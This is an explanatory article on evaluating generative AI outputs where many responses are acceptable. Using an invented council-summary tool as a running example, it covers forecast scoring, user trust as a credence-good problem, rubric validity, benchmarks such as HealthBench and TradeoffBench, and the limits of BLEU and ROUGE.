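# Evaluating generative AI when many different responses are acceptable, and what this does to user trust

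## What changes when there is no single right answer

Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound or computer code in response to a request. Evaluating a system usually means giving it a collection of requests and grading its responses. Builders, the companies and teams that make, test and release these systems, use the grades to choose between versions and to decide when one is ready. Grading is straightforward when a request has one right answer, as in arithmetic, but much of what people ask for has no single right answer. Two summaries of the same document can differ in nearly every sentence and both be good, and nothing that happens afterwards will show which was better.

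In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out that builders deliberately leave the range of uses open, which makes it hard to say precisely what an evaluation should measure. The same input can also give different outputs on different runs.

Suppose a builder offers city residents a tool for keeping up with their council. It summarises each meeting, recommends upcoming meetings that a resident might want to attend, and answers questions in conversation. The tool and all figures about it are invented.

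In an invented example, a four-hour meeting includes a rezoning vote, a budget amendment and forty minutes of public comment about a bus route. One summary opens with the vote, another goes neighbourhood by neighbourhood, and a third spends half its length on the bus route because most of the speakers came to talk about it. A response is acceptable if it meets every stated requirement for the task, even if other responses do too. If the builder requires only that a summary report every vote correctly, add nothing false and stay under 300 words, all three can be acceptable. The other two jobs also allow more than one acceptable response. A resident who cares about housing and has one free evening could reasonably go to the planning committee or to the budget hearing. If she asks why the council delayed a bike lane, the tool could give the official reason in a sentence, set out the dispute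 behind it, or ask which bike lane she means.

### When an outcome settles the matter

Weather forecasting, by contrast, has an observable outcome, a later event that shows whether a prediction was right. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain tomorrow, the outcome is whether it rains. A single day proves little, since an 80% forecast allows for some dry days. Over many days, though, anyone can count how often rain followed an 80% forecast. If it rained about 80% of those times, and the same holds for the other percentages, the forecaster has good calibration.

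Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted to score this kind of record with a single number that forecasters could not game. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he complained that the scoring systems of the time tempted forecasters into "playing the system" by issuing the forecast that would score best, whatever they believed about the weather. His test of a good scheme was that it "should influence the forecaster in no undesirable way". He doubted that any scheme could meet this test in general, but thought his own met it for probabilities.

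In the form now usual for yes-or-no events, the Brier score works as follows. Write 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, take the difference between that number and the forecast probability, square it, and average the squares over all the forecasts:

B = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability given on occasion i, and xᵢ is the outcome, either 1 or 0. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

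Suppose a forecaster says 80% on ten days and it rains on eight of them. Each rainy day contributes 0.2² = 0.04 and each dry day 0.8² = 0.64. The total is 1.60, and the average 0.16. A bolder colleague who said 100% on all ten days pays nothing for the eight rainy ones and a full point for each of the two dry ones, and ends up with 0.20. A timid one who said 50% throughout gets 0.25. (Brier's original formula also adds the squared error on "no rain", which doubles all these numbers and leaves the ranking as it was.)

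The result in the example holds for any frequency of rain. If it rains with frequency f and the forecaster always says p, her average score is (p − f)² + f(1 − f). The second term depends only on the weather, and the first is zero only when p equals f. Her best strategy is therefore to state the probability she actually expects.

Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Someone who knows only that it rains on three days in ten, and says 30% every morning, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Brier illustrated this with ten actual forecasts from a period in which it rained three times. On his doubled scale, where lower is better, a constant 30% would have scored 0.42, while the actual forecasts, which varied with the weather, scored 0.19. In a longer series of 85 forecasts, rain came only about half the time when the forecasters had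 put its chance at 80% or more. They could correct for this because the record showed both the direction and the size of the error.

The same method now works for AI. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which AI bots and professional forecasters put probabilities on the same questions. In spring 2026 these included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots to prevent copying, scored the forecasts once the outcomes were known, and excluded questions that it had annulled or that had resolution problems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that on the questions of May to August 2026, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question on the platform's scoring rule. If the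 two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

A second benchmark, ForecastBench, shows a similar result. It compares AI models with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 in October 2025, compared with 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. By July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, judged in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the gap had probably closed. One can dispute the size of these samples (the spring comparison at Metaculus used 99 questions) or the choice of questions, but there is no need to dispute what counts as a correct forecast.

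The outcomes needed to check predictions can also be missing. A bank that uses a model to estimate who will repay a loan lends to the applicants with good estimates and refuses the rest, so it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Suppose it refuses 300 of 1,000 applicants, and 200 of those 300 would have repaid. The model could look excellent on the 700 loans, calibration included, while being badly wrong about the applicants the bank refused. The missing outcomes aren't random, because they belong to the applicants the model rated lowest. The bank can learn some of them by lending to a few randomly chosen applicants it would otherwise refuse, and accepting the losses. Similarly, the builder of the council tool can see whether a resident went to a meeting the tool recommended, but learns little about the meetings it left out.

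### Three difficulties under one word

The word "subjective", which people often apply to tasks like summarising, conflates three difficulties: many responses are acceptable, there is never an outcome to check a response against, and people disagree about what is good. A task can have any one of these difficulties without the others.

A task can have many acceptable responses and still be easy to evaluate. Countless programs can sort a list of names alphabetically, and they may have hardly a line of code in common. But a few test lists show within a second whether a given program works, and people agree on what alphabetical order is.

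The refused loan applicant presents the reverse problem. Whether she would have repaid has one true answer, and everybody agrees on what repayment means. The only difficulty is that nobody can observe the outcome, because she never received the loan.

Disagreement can occur on its own. Suppose the council must choose between two bus routes, one quicker for commuters and one that stops at the hospital. A year later, the passenger counts and journey times are public. Residents still argue about whether the council chose well, and more data on journey times will not settle the argument, because some care more about the commuters and others about the patients. Each may hold that only one route was ever defensible.

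A summary of a council meeting has all three difficulties, but in different parts. Many choices of wording and order would be acceptable. Completeness lacks an observable outcome, because a resident who never heard about the drainage contract won't complain that the summary left it out. People differ on emphasis, since a shopkeeper and the parent of a small child want to know about different things. Other parts of the summary have none of these difficulties. For example, the minutes show whether the rezoning passed by five votes to four (invented figures again). An evaluator who dismisses the entire summary as subjective gives up an easy check on the vote count, and one who compares the entire summary with a single approved text will mark down good summaries for their phrasing.

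The difficulties are worth separating because they need different treatment. The mildest is the abundance of acceptable responses. The evaluator can check whether a response meets the requirements instead of whether it matches a particular text. The test lists do this for the sorting function, and a rubric, a written list of criteria, is meant to do it for prose. The problem is harder when there is no outcome to check the response against, because somebody has to judge it instead, and the evaluation is then only as good as that judgment. Adding more judges helps if their mistakes are independent, but it doesn't remove a real difference in values. Asking a thousand residents about emphasis instead of ten shows more precisely how the city divides, but the average of their answers may describe a summary that nobody wanted.

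Summaries can also be judged partly by an observable outcome. A builder could give residents the summary, quiz them about the meeting, and count correct answers. But the quiz covers only the questions its writer thought to ask, and choosing them reopens the dispute about emphasis. Even tests that seem conclusive can leave things out. Weidinger and colleagues describe how a builder might discover, by monitoring a product in use, that AI-written code runs correctly but that its users often misunderstand and misapply it. The builder would then have to test both whether the code works and whether people can read it.

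Brier's worry about forecasters gaming the score is more serious here. His score rewards honest forecasts because it compares them with the weather, which forecasters can't influence. When a person judges the responses instead, a builder can raise the score by making them better or by making them more to the judge's taste, for instance smoother or more confident in tone. There is no mathematical guarantee that responses the judge likes more are better.

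### Trust when the user cannot check

Most residents who use the council tool will never read an evaluation of it. They will read its summaries and decide whether to act on them. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on how people work with automated systems, defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. A user trusts an AI system when she expects it to serve her well in a situation where she could be harmed if it does not. She relies on the system when she acts on its response.

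Trust and reliance usually go together, but other factors also affect whether people rely on a tool. Lee and See mention operators who trust automation and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on. Conversely, a resident who doesn't trust the tool may still rely on its summary because written comments are due in an hour. A builder who counts daily users is measuring reliance and can conclude little about trust.

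The goal is calibrated trust, which matches how dependable the system is for the task at hand. Trust above that level is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. Lee and See describe cases of both. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and risked losing their benefits.

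"Calibration" can thus mean how well a forecaster's stated probabilities match what happened, or how well a user's trust matches the system's real capability. Researchers can judge the second only after someone has measured that capability. If the evaluation of the council tool is wrong, a researcher who compares residents' trust with it will be wrong about which residents trust the tool too much.

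Even an accurate overall average is of limited use for this purpose. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six imaginary self-driving systems, each with the same average performance of 62.5%. How winding the road is largely predicts one system's failures, and fog largely predicts another's. For two more, predicting failure requires both facts. The failures of the last two follow no simple pattern, and perhaps none at all. A passenger in the first car can learn when to take the wheel, while a passenger in the last has only the average to rely on. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for trust that distinguishes between a system's functions in this way. A resident with such trust might accept the tool's vote counts without checking them, but open the recording whenever it attributes a remark to a named councillor.

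A user can learn how far to trust a weather app by using it. She gets wet when a forecast is wrong, and over a few months her opinion of the app settles near what it deserves. Using AI summaries corrects her opinion of them only weakly, which makes them what economists call credence goods. Phillip Nelson had separated goods whose quality a buyer can inspect before paying, like a chair in a showroom, from goods whose quality she learns by using them, like a restaurant meal. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge, or can judge only at great expense, even after use.

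Car repair is the standard example. When a mechanic replaces a part and the car runs again, the customer can tell that the repair was sufficient, but not whether it was necessary (Chiu and Karni, 2020, *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*). The problem arises because the mechanic both diagnoses the fault and sells the repair. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, divide the possible results into too little treatment, too much treatment, and charges for work that nobody did. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. This fits the theory but is only suggestive, because doctors may differ from other patients in more than what they know.

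On this account, sellers stay honest mostly because of what a customer or a court can establish. Warranties help against inadequate treatment, and separating doctors from pharmacies removes a motive to overprescribe. Dulleck and Kerschbamer advise car owners to ask for the old part back. In their model, competition can produce honest service if customers are alike, if switching sellers after the diagnosis is too expensive, and if either the customer can verify the type of treatment or the seller is liable for an inadequate one. Chiu and Karni modelled customers who differ in how burdensome they find a second opinion, and suppliers with queues of varying length, and found no equilibrium free of fraud. These results come from models, but they suggest that competition alone is an unreliable substitute for verification.

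AI responses fit this picture in an important respect. *AI as a Credence Good* (2026) observes that users can generally see an AI service's price, interface and speed, but its reliability and the eventual cost of its errors often remain only partly visible even after use. The resident can tell that a summary is short and clear. To find out whether it left out something she needed, she would have to watch four hours of recording, which she used the tool to avoid. Somewhat like the mechanic, the tool both decides what she needs and supplies it. An evaluation by someone who has watched the recording gives her roughly the kind of evidence that the old part gives the car owner. Other industries have long depended on such checks. Weidinger and colleagues argue that people can trust bridges, medicines and food because others have tested them rigorously.

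The comparison fails in other respects. The mechanic in the economists' models knows what the car needs and may lie about it. The builder of the council tool often does not know whether a given summary is good, so requiring the builder to disclose everything it knows would not be enough. Someone would first have to find out whether the summary is good. The models also assume that the car has a definite fault and that an honest expert could name the right repair. There may be no right answer about what a summary should emphasize, in which case even the most honest expert could only report that residents want different things. Finally, some of the tool's output is not a credence good, because residents can find out for themselves whether it is correct. A resident given the wrong date for a hearing will discover the error when she arrives and finds the building closed. If the tool links each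 vote to the minutes, she can check it in half a minute.

Those easy checks carry a risk. A resident who has found the dates right twenty times may start to trust the summaries too, although correct dates are very weak evidence that a summary is good. An evaluation could correct her if she has reason to believe it. But she cannot verify a claim such as "Residents rated 92% of summaries good" (an invented figure) herself, and it means little until she knows which residents gave the ratings, which summaries they rated, and whether any of them had watched the meeting.

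## Writing down what makes a response acceptable

The invented claim that residents rated 92% of summaries good doesn't show what they meant by "good". One resident may have rewarded brevity and another attention to the bus route, in which case the figure combines ratings based on different criteria.

Social scientists have long had this problem with concepts like democracy and ideology, which nobody can observe directly and people define differently. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluating generative AI is the same kind of task as measuring these concepts, and adapts a 2001 framework by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier, which has four levels. The background concept is everything people might mean by a word. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, including what an observer would look for. The measurement instrument is the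 procedure for looking, such as instructions for raters and a scoring rule. The measurements are the resulting scores.

For the council tool, the background concept might be "helpful", which could mean quick to read, complete, neutral, or useful for deciding whether to attend next time. The builder has to choose a meaning, and might decide that a summary is helpful if a resident who missed the meeting can learn from it what the council decided, and learns nothing false. To give raters something they can check, the builder has them count the votes the summary reports correctly and the statements that neither the minutes nor the recording supports. The builder also needs a rule for combining the two counts, for example that the summary must report every vote correctly and contain no unsupported statements. The instrument is a rater with the minutes, the recording, a form, and instructions on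 awkward cases, such as whether "passed comfortably" is a false description of a 5–4 vote.

Builders tend to skip the second level. Wallach and colleagues cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models. Both have a general definition of a stereotype, but neither connects it to anything specific in a text, so the paid online workers who helped build the tests had to decide for themselves whether, say, a true generalisation about a group counts. An explicit definition also lets more people take part in the argument. A shopkeeper can object to the council tool's definition of "helpful" without knowing anything about software, but she would struggle to find the same choice in a scoring script.

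Even when the concept is defined, the meaning of a percentage depends on what was measured and where the examples came from. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) proposes that every such task should fit the template "measure the [amount] of a [concept] in [instances] from a [population]". The council tool's builder might measure the share of acceptable summaries among all summaries of the past year's regular meetings. That share would probably be higher for short, quiet meetings, and it would be lower if testers deliberately looked for meetings that confuse the tool.

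### Requirements and permitted variation

The builder's written standard should state both what every summary must do and what it may vary. Alongside the council tool's three requirements, on votes, false statements and length, it could say that a summary may cover the items in any order, be any length under 300 words, and sound formal or chatty. Listing these freedoms matters as much as listing the requirements, because otherwise a rater who would have opened with the rezoning vote may mark down a summary that opens with the bus route.

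Deciding whether a quality is a requirement or a preference can take judgment. A chatty tone is harmless, but "the council rammed the rezoning through" takes a side while arguably stating nothing false, so the builder may want to require wording that favours neither side. One way to decide is to imagine a summary that lacks the quality but is otherwise excellent, and ask whether the builder would refuse to publish it. If the builder would still publish it, the quality is a preference and belongs in a score instead of among the requirements.

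A summary can meet all three requirements without mentioning the forty minutes of public comment. Some residents would object that this is a serious omission. Wallach and colleagues treat such an objection as evidence about validity, meaning whether the scores reflect the concept they are supposed to reflect. They list seven kinds of such evidence.

Face validity, the most superficial kind, means only that the definition, the form and the scores look reasonable to people who examine them. Content validity means that the definition covers the important parts of the concept and that the instrument follows the definition. Wallach and colleagues' running example is a measure of text that demeans social groups. People with disabilities might point out that its definition omits a pattern they know well, being called "inspirational". An audit might find a software bug that leaves one count out of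 the total.

Other evidence comes from comparing the council summaries' scores with other information. The scores should roughly agree with an established measure of the same thing, such as a well-tested quiz on what residents learned (convergent validity). They should not closely track something different, such as word count (discriminant validity). They should fit what people already know, for instance that the tool makes more mistakes when the recording is poor (hypothesis validity). They should also help predict outside events, such as how many residents write to ask the clerk what the council decided (predictive validity).

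Consequential validity concerns the effects of measuring. If an evaluation checks only whether a meeting summary reports the votes, the builder has a reason to leave out the comments of residents who spoke.

Wallach and colleagues argue that checking an instrument against a set of labelled examples, as many engineers would say they already do, tests one narrow kind of validity and assumes that the labels are right. They concede that nobody can say in general how much evidence is enough, only that the standard should rise with the stakes.

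### From requirements to a score

Many summaries will meet every requirement, but the builder may still want to know which are better. A rubric can rank them by assigning points to each criterion, with negative points for faults. In an invented rubric for the council tool, a summary earns 5 points for explaining what each decision changes for residents, 4 for giving the date of the next step, and 3 for conveying the main points of public comment, and it loses 3 for using unexplained procedural jargon. A common scoring rule divides the points a response earned by the most it could have earned. A summary that explains the decisions and conveys public comment, but omits the date and is full of jargon, scores (5 + 3 − 3) / 12, or 42%.

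Adding and subtracting points lets strengths compensate for faults, so requirements should not be scored this way. Suppose the builder had simply subtracted 6 points for a false claim. A summary that included an invented vote but earned every available point would score (12 − 6) / 12, or 50%, which is higher than the score of the accurate but jargon-filled one. A larger penalty would not reliably fix this, because a longer rubric could offer enough points to outweigh it. It is safer to check the requirements first and score only the summaries that pass.

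The best-known large rubric-based test is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025 to evaluate how AI systems respond in conversations about health. For its 5,000 conversations, 262 physicians wrote rubrics with 48,562 criteria in all and a median of 11 per conversation (Zheng, Li and colleagues, *ClinConsensus*, 2026). A language model generated most of the conversations from situations that physicians had listed (*Medmarks*, 2026). Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, excluding zero. A language model, originally OpenAI's GPT-4.1, decides separately for each criterion whether the response meets it. The final score averages the conversations equally, however many criteria each has, and any average below zero counts as zero (*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, 2026).

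OpenAI checked the grader by comparing its decisions with those of physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other, with both rates between 55% and 75%. The grader also scored 0.709 on macro F1, which gives equal weight to how well it identifies criteria that a response met and criteria that it missed. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria in this comparison as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would be right 77% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only about 0.44.

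So the grader does much better than a trivial one and about as well as another physician would. But the comparison used only 34 criteria, which apply to many conversations and cover behaviour such as sending someone to emergency care. It gives no direct evidence of how well the grader applies the tens of thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for single conversations.

### The 2026 successors

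OpenAI followed in 2026 with HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks selected from 15,079 conversations that clinicians had with AI systems. OpenAI deliberately made it hard. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the examples came from doctors trying to expose weaknesses in the models, and that the selection overrepresented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. At launch, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside a product for clinicians and 48.1 on its own. Responses written by physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. The Decoder notes a conflict of interest, because OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it.

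ClinConsensus, from Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba, covers Chinese medical practice with 2,500 cases. Its physicians tried rubrics of different lengths. Short ones missed essential content, and long ones included minor details. Most cases needed between 28 and 32 criteria, so the team fixed the number at 30. The team weighted all criteria equally. They acknowledge that this ignores that some errors are more dangerous than others, and they leave weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

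On average, each of eleven models from early 2026 met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria. Zheng and colleagues worried that a response could earn scattered points while leaving out most of what mattered, so they added a second score that gives no credit until a response meets 10 of the 30 criteria. They chose 10 because answers written by physicians met 10.19 on average. A response that meets s criteria scores max(0, s − 9)/21. The models scored between 17.8% and 32.9% on this measure, and Zheng and colleagues call the difference a persistent gap in coverage.

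Much of that gap, however, comes from the scoring formula. The best model, GPT-5.2, met 52.1% of the criteria, or between 15 and 16 per response. If every response had met that many, all would have cleared the threshold comfortably, yet the second score would still have been about 32%. The formula also gives higher scores to uneven performance, which seems contrary to its purpose. Two responses that meet 15 criteria each average 29%, while one that meets 5 and one that meets 25 average 38%. Sorting the criteria by type gives better support for the original worry. The models met 60.2% of the generic criteria, on matters like communication and disclaimers, but only 38.8% of those about the medical content of the particular case.

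In both tests, physicians met fewer than half of the criteria that other physicians had written. Doctors may leave out things that patients need. The rubrics may also include more than a good, short answer would, because their writers could list everything desirable without stopping where a busy doctor would. The scores fit either explanation, so "outperforms doctors" means only that a system met more of the listed criteria.

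### Criteria change as people read

People writing a rubric often don't know what they want until they see responses. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shreya Shankar and colleagues watched nine people who build products with language models use a tool for grading outputs. The participants needed criteria to grade, but grading also led them to add criteria for failures they had not imagined and to reinterpret old ones. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Nine people are too few to show how common it is, but it is easy to see how it happens. Someone writing a rubric for summaries probably wouldn't think to forbid reporting a councillor's joke as a policy proposal until they had seen a summary do it.

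Drift can improve a rubric. In Chouldechova and colleagues' framework, findings at a later stage can lead an evaluator to revise the definition. But drift makes grades hard to compare. If a rater becomes stricter about jargon halfway through 200 summaries, the system whose summaries came first has an advantage. A rater may also get used to a common fault and relax the criterion that forbids it, so that the system's output changes the standard used to judge it.

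The usual remedy is to let the criteria drift early and then stop changing them. The council tool's builder could have several people grade thirty summaries, discuss their disagreements, rewrite the rubric, and repeat this until the changes become trivial. The builder would then fix the wording and grade a fresh set of summaries to get the result it reports. If a serious new failure turns up later, the builder should change the rubric and grade everything again, including the old version of the tool. Regrading takes a lot of work, which is a reason to put more effort into the first thirty summaries.

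### When the criteria conflict

A rubric may not determine which of two responses is better, even if it is stable and the scores on each criterion are perfectly accurate. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks how to get to campus. Response A lists walking, which is free, and the bus, which is faster for longer trips. Response B briefly recommends a single option. The rubric has four criteria, and each response meets two of them.

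| Criterion | Met by | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | A | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions the cost | A | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | B | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | B | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| **Total for A** | | **0.70** | **0.30** |
| **Total for B** | | **0.30** | **0.70** |

Response A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under the first weighting and loses by the same margin under the second. If the rubric permits both weightings, it favours neither response, and anyone who names a winner has added a judgment about whether detail matters more than brevity.

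Pan and colleagues turn this into a rule. For each criterion k, write xₖ = 1 if only A meets it, −1 if only B does, and 0 if they are equal. With weights wₖ that add up to 1, A's lead is

D = Σ wₖ × xₖ

A verdict for A is supported only if D is above zero under every permitted weighting, and a verdict for B only if D is always below zero. In the travel example, D ranges from −0.40 to +0.40, so neither verdict is supported. The rubric's writer can settle this without giving exact weights. If she requires naming two options to carry at least 0.6 of the total weight, A wins under every remaining weighting. If she instead allows any positive weights, A wins only when it is at least as good as B on every criterion and better on at least one.

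Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench to test whether language models respect this limit when they act as judges. Its tasks are simple, such as saying which of two numbers is larger, and software can verify each response on five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. Of its 4,200 pairs of responses, 1,345 are conflicts, in which each response is better on at least one criterion. In the main experiment, the researchers gave the judges the exact result on each criterion, so the judges didn't have to read the responses. They also told the judges to declare every conflict undetermined, and not to invent weights or choose the response that wins on more criteria.

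Six openly available models, answering without first writing out their reasoning, correctly judged every pair in which one response was better overall or the two were equal. On the conflicts, they named an unsupported winner in 9% to 81% of cases, depending on the model. Pan and colleagues then swapped the labels A and B. In 577 instances a model chose the same response both times, and it was always the response that met more criteria, even though the instruction had forbidden deciding by majority count. Many of the other choices changed with the labels.

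Reasoning nearly eliminated the error. Three models that reasoned before answering broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments on conflicts. The results were less clear-cut when judges had to read the responses themselves. When the prompt stated the rule, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol named no winner in 400 presentations of a conflict. Without the rule, it named a winner in 176 presentations, and in 119 of those it gave no indication of the trade-off it had made. The output format also changed, so the missing rule may not explain the whole difference. Even a reasoning model that follows a rule about trade-offs can't discover a priority that the rubric's writer never set.

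The conflicts in TradeoffBench are artificial, so their number can't be used to estimate how often real rubrics leave a comparison undecided. To study that, Pan and colleagues applied their rule to scores from people instead of AI judges. In HUMAINE, people compared two AI systems on four criteria and also picked an overall winner. In 78% of 30,425 comparisons, one system was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Where the person had also picked an overall winner, the rule disagreed with that choice in only 0.9% of cases. Real criteria thus often favor the same system, although people who like a system may simply score it higher on everything.

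A second collection, MultiPref, has four people judge each pair of responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and then overall. When Pan and colleagues applied the rule to one person's scores on the three criteria, the result contradicted her overall choice in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When they used the average of the other three people's scores instead, it contradicted her choice in 28.8%. The computer applied the same rule correctly both times, so a verdict can follow from a rubric and still be wrong for a particular user because she would have scored the criteria differently.

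### Declaring a trade-off, naming no winner, or letting users choose

Suppose the builder has two versions of the council tool that both meet every requirement. One conveys more of the public comment, and the other fits on a phone screen. The builder can declare which quality matters more, report that neither version won, or offer residents both.

Declaring a trade-off produces a decision that others can inspect and dispute. It only works if the builder sets the weights before seeing the results, since in the travel example anyone who knows the scores can pick a weighting to produce either winner. Declared trade-offs also introduce errors. For HUMAINE, Pan and colleagues permitted any weighting that gave each of the four criteria between 20% and 40%. This settled 756 more comparisons, but the rule disagreed with people's overall choice in 3.9% of them, about four times as often as before.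 When they instead inferred the permitted weights from up to four earlier choices by each person in MultiPref, 15% of the newly decided cases were wrong. An error rate of 4% may be acceptable for a decision about summaries, but at 15% it looks better to ask the person again.

Reporting no winner is the most accurate description of such a result, and HUMAINE suggests that doing so need not prevent an evaluation from reaching a conclusion when most comparisons are clear. The builder still has to release something, and it can legitimately keep the old version or pick the cheaper one, as long as it says why and doesn't present the choice as a finding about quality.

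Letting residents choose respects their differences best, and a setting for short or full summaries is easy to offer. Choice works better for qualities residents can see, such as length, than for omissions, which they mostly can't. No setting should let a resident make summaries less accurate. The council tool should probably enforce the requirements for everyone and let residents set length and emphasis. The council should also publish the weighting behind the default, which many residents will never change.

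### How a bad rubric shows itself

An easy way to test a rubric is to write a terrible response that passes it. For the council tool, someone could copy "Item 7(b) carried 5–4" and similar lines from the minutes. The result would pass because it reports every vote, contains nothing false and stays under 300 words, but few residents could learn from it what the council decided. So the requirements no longer match the definition they came from. Evaluators can also score a response that well-informed people admire. If it scores badly, they should check which criteria it failed and decide whether to keep them.

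Disagreement between careful graders can also be a sign of a fault, but rewording the criteria may not fix it. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians split on 22.5% of the judgments in HealthBench's check of its grader. Which criterion they were applying explained at most 7% of the variation in whether they disagreed. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation more than doubled the odds of a split, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. But missing information accounted for only about 3% of the variation, and most of the variation remained specific to the individual case.

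A system can score badly against a sound rubric because it received only part of the conversation. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, tested their company's medical system on HealthBench Professional and found that the standard evaluation code passed on only the user's last message. In 115 of the 525 tasks, that message was a follow-up. A system might receive a request for a table of permitted foods without the earlier question about the diet, and the grader would then mark its response against a rubric written for the whole conversation. Passing on the full conversation raised their system's score by 5.0 or 6.3 percentage points, depending on the grading model, without any change to the system.

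## Comparing a response with reference answers

Someone has to read a response to grade it with a rubric. In the early 2000s, researchers who built translation and summarisation systems couldn't pay people to do this after every change to the software, and no program could do it. Instead, they had a program count the words each response shared with a reference answer, which is a response that someone had written or approved in advance.

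### Counting shared words

Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced BLEU, a score for translations, in 2002. It measures precision, the share of the response that also occurs in the reference. Single words alone would give full marks to a scrambled sentence, so the program also counts sequences of two, three and four words. In the standard version,

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

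Here pₙ is the share of the response's n-word sequences that occur in the reference. Each sequence counts at most as many times as it appears in the reference. If the reference is "The council delayed the vote until March", a response that repeats "the" seven times gets 2/7 for single words, not 7/7. BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 if the response is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − r/c) if it is shorter, where r and c are the lengths of the reference and the response. Every word of the response "The council" matches, but it has only two words and the reference has seven, so its BP is e^(−2.5), or about 0.08.

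For summaries, the greater worry is usually what they leave out. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, therefore introduced a family of scores that compare a system's summary with summaries written by people. Its simplest member measures recall, the share of the reference that also occurs in the response:

ROUGE-N = matching n-word sequences / all n-word sequences in the reference

Other measures in the family use the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, or shared pairs of words that may have other words between them.

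Suppose the council tool's reference is again "The council delayed the vote until March", and two versions of the tool describe the decision differently.

| | "Councillors put off their decision to March" | "The council delayed the vote until May" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct? | Yes | No |
| Shared words | 1 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Shared two-word sequences | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Shared three-word sequences | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
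| Shared four-word sequences | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| BLEU | 0 | 0.81 |

The false sentence scores much higher. BLEU gives no credit for synonyms, and the wrong month counts as only one mismatched word, although the month is what a resident most needs to know. This example is a little unfair as a test of BLEU, which its designers meant for whole collections of sentences. Chance differences in wording can even out across a collection, but only if the systems being compared paraphrase about equally often. A system that rewords more than the other will lose points throughout the collection.

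Translation suits the method better than most tasks, because the original sentence fixes the meaning and good translations tend to share words. Acceptable replies in a conversation can vary much more. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, tested scores that compare a chatbot's reply with a single target reply. The scores correlated very weakly with human ratings for conversations on Twitter, and not at all for technical conversations about the Ubuntu operating system. *On the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems with Next Utterance Classification* (2016) gives as one reason that such scores cannot account for "the vast space of acceptable outputs in natural conversation".

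Those chatbots were primitive, but better systems probably make the problem worse, because more of their replies are good but absent from the references. Any improvement on a human-written reference also counts against the system, and Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, says that comparing a system's text with such a reference no longer makes sense if the system may write better than people do.

Researchers still use these scores widely. By 2010, according to Reiter, the field expected papers on translation to report BLEU and papers on summarisation to report ROUGE. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025 and found BLEU in 81.5% of those on translation. It was also the most frequent automatic score in papers on dialogue, years after the finding about Twitter and Ubuntu. *Natural Language Generation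 in Healthcare* (2025) counted ROUGE in 74 of 113 studies and BLEU in 60. The scores take few resources to compute, give the same number every time, and allow comparison with older results. But Yang and colleagues found that papers use such general-purpose scores as a stand-in for quality without specifying which quality they mean.

### More references, then similar meanings

One fix is to write several references and give credit for a match with any of them. Suppose the builder adds "Councillors postponed their decision to March". The correct response now shares five of its seven words with a reference, and its BLEU score rises from 0 to 0.43, but the false response still scores 0.81.

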